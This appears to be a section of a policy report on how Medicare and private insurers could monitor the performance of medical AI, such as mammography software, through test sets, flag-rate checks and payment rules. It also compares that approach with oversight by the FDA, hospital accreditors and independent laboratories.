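The first check uses a stored set of mammograms from women whose outcomes are known. An independent body would run each new version on the set before the payer agreed to pay for it. The body would have to keep the images secret, so that makers could not train their software on them, and replace them as scanners changed. This check would catch a bad update within days. It would miss problems caused by new patients or equipment, because the images stay the same between replacements.

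The second check is the flag rate, the share of scans the program marks as suspicious, which is available immediately in the maker's log. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% with the same error rates takes about 3,100 scans, or just over a day for the large payer. A single hospital could detect it in under four months, and would detect a threefold jump like the one in the British study within about a week. The payer can use a change in the flag rate to decide where to investigate, but not to judge whether the program has become better or worse.

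Pooling is much less useful if the software adapts separately at each hospital, because it no longer shows clearly how any one version performs. The payer must again depend on the hospital's five years of screening. A payer could reasonably decline to cover such software unless its changes stay within narrow limits.

### From a finding to a payment decision

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A program that still has a sensitivity of 90% has a 5% chance of failing each quarterly test, and so a 19% chance of failing at least one in a year. If a payer monitors five such programs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail a test during the year. A payer that stopped paying after any failure would soon be denying payment for products that still work.

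It could require two failures in a row before stopping. A sound program would fail two particular tests in succession only 0.25% of the time. But a program that had really dropped to 85% would fail both only 64% of the time, so the payer should take smaller steps after the first failure. The following scheme is one possibility:

| Finding | Payer's response |
|---|---|
| Flag rate or failure rate moves outside its agreed range | Warn hospitals and give the maker 30 days to explain |
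| New version fails on the stored mammograms | Keep paying only for the previous version |
| Sensitivity is below the minimum on one type of scanner | Stop paying for use with that scanner |
| False alarms rise but sensitivity holds | Cut the price to reflect the cost of extra tests |
| Overall sensitivity fails the test once | Require a second reader and check the medical records |
| Overall sensitivity fails again in new patients | Stop paying |
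| Maker or hospital doesn't send its data | Stop paying after a fixed grace period |

A price cut is appropriate for a tool that has become less useful, but not for one that misses cancers, because the hospital may keep using it and it will miss just as many. *Valuing diagnostic AI* (Kirchhoff, Schieder and colleagues, 2025) proposes a points system that would tie the fee to the difficulty of the diagnosis and the AI's contribution to it. The paper suggests that the system's auditable feedback could support payments that adjust over time. A payer could add measured performance to the calculation, but should pay nothing if performance falls below a set minimum.

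The rule on missing data may be the most important. Without it, a maker with poor results would do better to send no data. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless confirmatory data arrive. A payer could similarly let coverage of each version lapse unless its data arrive, as Germany removes apps whose makers don't prove a benefit in time.

A payer that stops paying for a program also has to make sure hospitals have a safe alternative. A clinic that used the program in place of a second radiologist can't hire one immediately, so the payer could keep covering the screening itself and pay for extra readings during a short transition. If the fault seemed dangerous, the payer should tell the FDA at once, because it can only withhold payment, and hospitals could keep using the program at their own expense.

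Medicare's present coverage terms would not support monitoring a changing algorithm this way. CMS or its contractors would need to write the tests and the consequences of failing them into the terms from the start, and keep a current list of the products and versions that qualify. Otherwise, a contractor that found a failing algorithm would have to reopen its local coverage determination while payments continued.

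### What it would cost hospitals

The staff time required depends mostly on whether people enter the data by hand. If a hospital spent five minutes on each of 10,000 screens a year, the work would take 833 hours, nearly half of a full-time job. If computers transferred the routine details and staff spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 500 women with suspicious results, it would take about 83 hours. Part of this work is not new, because American mammography clinics must already follow up positive results and obtain the biopsy findings.

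If the payer added $1 per screen for reporting, the hospital would receive $10,000 a year, enough to pay for 200 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. That would cover the second method but not the first. The large payer would spend $1 million a year, which looks small compared with the cost of a million screens but excludes the registry itself and the work of connecting hospitals' computer systems.

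Paying hospitals for each complete record would also give them a reason to keep reporting. Hospitals in the defibrillator registry had no such reason after Medicare dropped its requirement.

CMS has said that it doesn't want to build a large reporting apparatus for AI. Stephanie Carlton, the agency's deputy administrator, said at the event covered by Fierce Healthcare that CMS's job was to decide which health outcomes to monitor, and that it was working on a framework for doing so. The scheme above is broadly compatible with that aim, because hospitals supply only a version number, biopsy results and an occasional check of medical records. The rest comes from existing claims and logs.

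Keeping the reporting burden low limits what the payer can learn. Claims and logs may not include a patient's race or the type of scanner, and the payer can't tell from them why radiologists ignored a correct warning. A payer could collect this information from a rotating sample of hospitals instead of all of them. It would find problems in small groups of patients more slowly, but most hospitals would avoid the extra work in any given year.

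Even a light scheme would be harder for small clinics than for large hospitals, because connecting their systems costs about the same however few women they screen. The payer could exempt small clinics from sending biopsy results and rely on claims and the maker's logs instead. It should not exempt them from the flag-rate check, because a program may be most likely to fail unnoticed at a clinic with old equipment and few patients.

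Software may take over some of the reviewing. At the HHS event, Haider Warraich of ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, described a programme to develop AI that treats patients with heart failure. The programme also supports teams building a "supervisory layer" to help people oversee such tools after deployment. Similar software could flag possible errors in radiology reports far more cheaply than staff can. But it could also drift, so the payer would have to compare a sample of its findings with those of human reviewers.

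## How far insurers' oversight reaches and whether it is legitimate

A payer can monitor an AI tool only if it knows it is paying for the tool. Much of the AI in American medicine never appears on an insurance claim, because hospitals, doctors or patients buy it themselves.

### AI that no insurer reviews

Medicare can't tell when AI is used to read a mammogram if its payment for the AI is packaged with its payment for the mammogram. When women pay for the AI reading themselves, as some of RadNet's patients do, no insurer reviews it.

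Prediction models inside electronic health records, the systems in which hospitals keep patients' notes and results, are much more common. Some flag patients who may be deteriorating or are likely to return after discharge. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024. Of these hospitals, 80% had models from the company that sold them the record system, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. About nine in ten used the models to predict how inpatients would fare.

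Medicare pays the same amount for a hospital stay whether or not the hospital uses models such as the Epic Sepsis Model. The number of hospital stays in a single evaluation of that model was more than twice the number of AI retinal screening claims that Kevin Wu and colleagues found in American insurance data.

AI models built in-house can bypass payers altogether. In *New Innovation Models in Medical AI*, Price, Sachs and Eisenberg (2022) observed that health systems and insurers were developing AI for their own use. They concluded that being able to satisfy regulators and payers mattered less for this kind of innovation than for new drugs and devices.

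Note-taking assistants listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 1,744 of the 2,784 American hospitals using Epic's record system (62.6%) had adopted one by June 2025. The count includes every hospital in an adopting health system, even if few doctors at that hospital used the tool. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that offered an assistant to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included its output.

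Insurers don't review AI note-taking assistants, but they pay for some of their effects, because a more complete note can support a claim for a more complex, better-paid visit. Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* reports that PHTI found AI note-taking was increasing billing intensity and medical spending. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, warned in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term.

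Doctors also consult AI directly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% of respondents used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. A survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 35% used AI to search the literature. These figures include specialised medical products as well as general chatbots. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose to a doctor, the insurer may see the prescription but not the chatbot's advice.

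By comparison, few patients have had AI services that Medicare covers. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington research group, reports that only three of these services reached more than 10,000 Medicare patients between 2018 and 2023, and five more reached between 1,000 and 5,000. Coverage of plaque analysis has grown since then, but insurers probably still review only a small part of the AI that American clinicians use. The exact share can't be calculated from adoption surveys, because they count hospitals and doctors, not the decisions that AI affects.

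Payment policy may push hospitals toward unreviewed tools. Bettelheim cites the Bipartisan Policy Center's finding that narrow Medicare payment has led health systems to favor administrative AI, which brings a more reliable financial return. Stricter coverage rules for diagnostic AI could strengthen that preference.

### The case for payers as overseers

In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute, former MedPAC vice chair Amol Navathe makes a strong case for oversight by payers. Because using AI on one more patient costs almost nothing, payment rules based on clinicians' time and skill can encourage overuse of software that does little for patients. Software can get a billing code without meeting a standard of clinical effectiveness, and the temporary add-on payments for new technology don't weigh improvement against cost. Navathe thinks coverage with evidence development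 (CED) may be the only current way for Medicare to take effectiveness into account.

Supporters of insurer oversight describe questions that payers can ask but usually don't. Payers ask about benefit when they hold a formal review, as Medicare's contractors did for plaque analysis, but Medicare covered most of the software services on MedPAC's 2024 list without such a review.

The second argument, that payers hold long-term data, is sounder for Medicare than for private insurers, whose members change plans. But even Medicare can't judge a particular program from claims data alone.

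Supporters also point out that a payer can stop paying for a product because evidence is missing, without a recall and without having to show that the product is dangerous, as Germany has done with health apps. Medicare has this power but has rarely used it against disappointing technologies. For example, it kept paying a separate fee for computer-aided mammography for many years.

### Whether evidence demands delay access

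Device makers argue that patients lose when payment lags behind FDA authorisation. If a stroke program works, some stroke patients will fare worse each month hospitals go without it. AdvaMed, the makers' trade association, told the health department in February 2026 that unclear and inconsistent Medicare policies significantly limit access to AI. TechTarget quotes an industry representative complaining that a company may have to take its evidence to the medical directors of six Medicare contractors.

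Not all cases of late payment support the complaint that insurers' evidence standards are too strict. Medicare paid for plaque analysis before any coverage review, the delay for LumineticsCore was over separate payment rather than coverage, and Pear Therapeutics' software had no benefit category. Weaker evidence standards would not have solved these problems.

The Bipartisan Policy Center holds that most AI doesn't fit Medicare's benefit categories. AdvaMed's *Medicare Policy at the Crossroads*, a report it commissioned with a consultancy, argues instead that the statute already gives CMS room to pay for AI software. If AdvaMed is right, CMS could remove some of the delay without new legislation or lower evidence standards.

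The charge of duplicate review is partly fair. A payer that asks whether a test improves treatment isn't repeating the FDA's review, but Medicare contractors and private insurers often read the same papers to answer the same question. Some of them did share the work on plaque analysis. A public assessment that every payer could use would save makers more work, though any mistake in it would spread to every payer that relied on it.

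AdvaMed also objects to parts of the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, including "blanket recommendations for enhanced post-market oversight". It wants the FDA to monitor the riskiest systems more closely and established ones less. That is a reasonable way to divide limited effort, but if payers reduced their evidence demands at the same time, much of the AI on sale would have no outside check after authorisation.

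AdvaMed suggests that the FDA make more use of conditional authorisation, with duties after sale, for new kinds of device. It also asks Medicare to keep software in its new technology payment groups for at least five years, partly so that hospitals can collect adequate data. Medicare could agree on condition that makers report how their software performs. Makers would then get the stable price they want, and Medicare would have evidence before it set a permanent price.

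### Who should answer for performance

Provider groups told the FDA in October that responsibility should lie with the companies that build the software, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A hospital usually can't inspect how a commercial model works, and may see too few cases to notice a moderate fall in accuracy.

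Doctors have another reason to agree. In a Medical Economics interview (2026), a health technology expert said that liability for an autonomous program's mistakes is mostly unclear, but that responsibility for AI prescribing generally falls on the physician. Respondents to the American Medical Association's survey ranked clear liability rules first, and surveillance after a product goes on sale second, among seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI.

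However, the developer can't always see when a hospital's new scanner changes how a program behaves, or when staff use the program wrongly. A fair division of responsibility would make the developer answer for each version of the program, and the hospital for its equipment, staff training and local settings.

Many hospitals already do some monitoring of their own. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored or evaluated at least some of it after installation, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know. The hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited took part, so actual monitoring may be less common.

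American insurance makes it hard to hold the developer responsible through payment, because Medicare pays the hospital, which pays the developer. If Medicare stops covering a faulty program, the hospital loses the income but may still owe the licence fee. To avoid this, the hospital would need a contract that suspended the fee or let it cancel when a payer withdrew coverage, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get one. German insurers, by contrast, can demand refunds directly from an app's maker.

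### The case against insurers

The main objection to private insurers as overseers is that they save money by denying coverage. An insurer pays for a preventive test now, but the savings may come years later, when the patient has joined another plan or Medicare. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to ask for long-term evidence even when shorter studies are convincing.

Insurers' conduct so far is mixed. Most of the largest insurers followed Medicare in covering plaque analysis, despite its price, while Kaiser Permanente insisted on evidence about long-term outcomes. That request is medically sound, but it also serves an insurer's financial interest. An outsider could more easily tell a scientific objection from a financial one if the insurer had stated beforehand what result would persuade it to cover the analysis.

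Insurers often don't give that much detail, and some of their criteria are proprietary. Their record with their own software also weakens their standing as judges of other companies' products. According to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, many insurers keep no record of how accurate their own models are and don't check them for bias.

Patients' access also depends on their plan, as Kaiser Permanente's separate rules for its Medicare members show. Plans may reasonably differ in what they cover, as they do in premiums. But a judgement that a program is unsafe should apply to everyone who might use it, and an insurer can enforce that judgement only for its own members.

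Medicare is better placed on most of these points, because it makes its formal determinations in public and most of its patients stay for life. But it still has a budget to protect, and it makes many payments without a formal determination.

### The limits of a payer's authority

Medicare decides what it will pay for but does not license products, so CMS cannot order a maker to repair a program, nor can it stop a hospital from using one at its own expense. Courts have repeatedly let Medicare cover products more narrowly than the FDA approved them, so Medicare can lawfully apply its own evidence test. Navathe still thinks Congress may need to give CMS new authority to consider clinical effectiveness when it covers and prices AI. The "reasonable and necessary" test already includes effectiveness, but it has little effect when Medicare pays for software through a billing code or a packaged payment.

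Private plans are bound by their contracts with members and by insurance law. States regulate the policies that insurers sell, but many employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. States cannot regulate these self-insured plans, which fall under federal jurisdiction, as the law professor Daniel Schwarcz told PYMNTS in discussing state laws on insurers' own use of AI. The same limit would probably apply if a state told health plans what evidence to require for an AI test or made them publish their reasons.

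Appeals are a weak remedy because a successful appeal doesn't correct the coverage policy for everyone else, and nobody appeals when an insurer pays for a test that doesn't work.

### Rural and safety-net hospitals

Hospitals with less money and fewer staff have the most difficulty meeting new evidence requirements. Chang and colleagues found large differences in who used predictive AI in 2024:

| Comparison | Lower use | Higher use |
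|---|---|---|
| Location | Rural: 56% | Urban: 81% |
| Size | Fewer than 100 beds: 59% | 400 beds or more: 96% |
| Affiliation | Independent: 37% | Part of a hospital system: 86% |
| Critical access status (small, remote hospitals) | Critical access: 50% | Other: 80% |

Safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, sometimes adopt AI more often than other hospitals. In the study of Epic hospitals, those with Medicare's designation for serving a disproportionate share of low-income patients were more likely to have a note-taking assistant (64.3% against 57.8%, after adjustment for other differences). Hospitals with the weakest finances were less likely to have one than those with the strongest (58.0% against 67.6%). The study left out hospitals that don't use Epic, so it provides limited evidence about the poorest hospitals.

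A separate insurance payment can help a hospital that couldn't otherwise afford the software. But the Bipartisan Policy Center found that use of AI was much higher in wealthy, metropolitan areas, and suggested that fragmented payment contributed to the gap. Small health care businesses named payment and liability among their concerns about AI, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within the federal government.

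Refusing to pay for AI eye screening may also do more harm in a rural area, where a diabetic patient may have no eye specialist to see instead. PHTI's *Clinical AI* recommends comparing AI with current standards of care and asking for more evidence as the clinical risk rises. A payer that compares an AI program with care at a specialist centre may reject it even though it would help these rural patients.

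That is a reason to set a realistic comparison, not to drop the follow-up. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that many rural and poorer hospitals can't monitor AI continuously. These hospitals would benefit most if a payer or registry pooled their results, as long as someone else paid for the connection and analysis. Requiring every hospital to measure each program's accuracy itself would probably lead some to give up useful tools.

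### Alternatives to a payer's check

The FDA, hospital accreditors and independent laboratories could each do part of the oversight. They differ in which tools they can examine and how they can respond to a bad result.

| Overseer | Tools within reach | What it can see | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | AI that it pays for, mainly services billed separately | Later care, plus any data it makes a condition of payment | Lower payment or none |
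| FDA | Software that counts as a medical device | Makers' tests, problem reports and studies it has ordered | Corrections, recalls and limits on sale |
| Hospital accreditor | Any AI the hospital uses, including models it built | Hospital policies and records of local checks | Loss of accreditation or certification |
| Independent laboratory | Programs that someone submits | Accuracy on test cases, version by version | Nothing, unless others require a pass |

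The FDA has the strongest powers over a faulty product because it can act for every patient, regardless of who pays. But it has less information about products after they are sold. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, most makers of AI devices don't have to monitor performance continuously unless something requires it, such as an FDA order to study a device already in use. The agency also can't oversee software outside the legal definition of a device, and some makers design their products to stay outside it.

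A stronger FDA programme would need agreement on when makers must collect data and what decline in performance should prompt action. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Device makers raise the same objection to payers' evidence demands, so moving oversight to the FDA would not end the dispute.

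Accreditation could cover the tools that payers and the FDA miss. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. Its five areas include governance, reducing bias, and monitoring safety performance (HIT Consultant, 2026). An accreditor can ask who checks a hospital's sepsis model or note-taking assistant and what the hospital did after an error. But even a hospital with good procedures may see too few patients to detect a decline in a tool's performance, and hospitals with poor procedures can choose not to apply.

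Independent laboratories would be better at comparing products. A laboratory could run several fracture programs on the same X-rays, then test each update before hospitals installed it. There is demand for this. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of doctors said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. An official at the HHS event in June said respondents to the department's request for information wanted help defining what makes a clinical AI tool good.

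A laboratory would not see how doctors respond to the program, or how it performs on a particular hospital's scanners. The laboratory's independence would depend on its funding. If makers paid for the tests and could choose among laboratories, they might favor the most lenient one. A payer could reduce that risk by choosing the laboratory and refusing to cover versions of the program that had not passed.

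Medicare could also oversee AI without relying on a claim for each tool, because hospitals must meet its conditions of participation, a set of health and safety standards, to receive any Medicare payment. These conditions had no requirements specific to AI in February 2026, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. CMS could require hospitals to keep a list of the clinical AI they use, record the versions, and name the person responsible for responding to errors. That would extend oversight to prediction models, note-taking assistants and software that hospitals build themselves.

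Expelling a hospital from Medicare over one faulty model would be far out of proportion, so a rule enforced by expulsion would work best for basic duties, where a hospital can correct failures after an inspection. A critical access hospital with 20 beds could probably keep a list of its models, but it would need outside help to measure the accuracy of every one.
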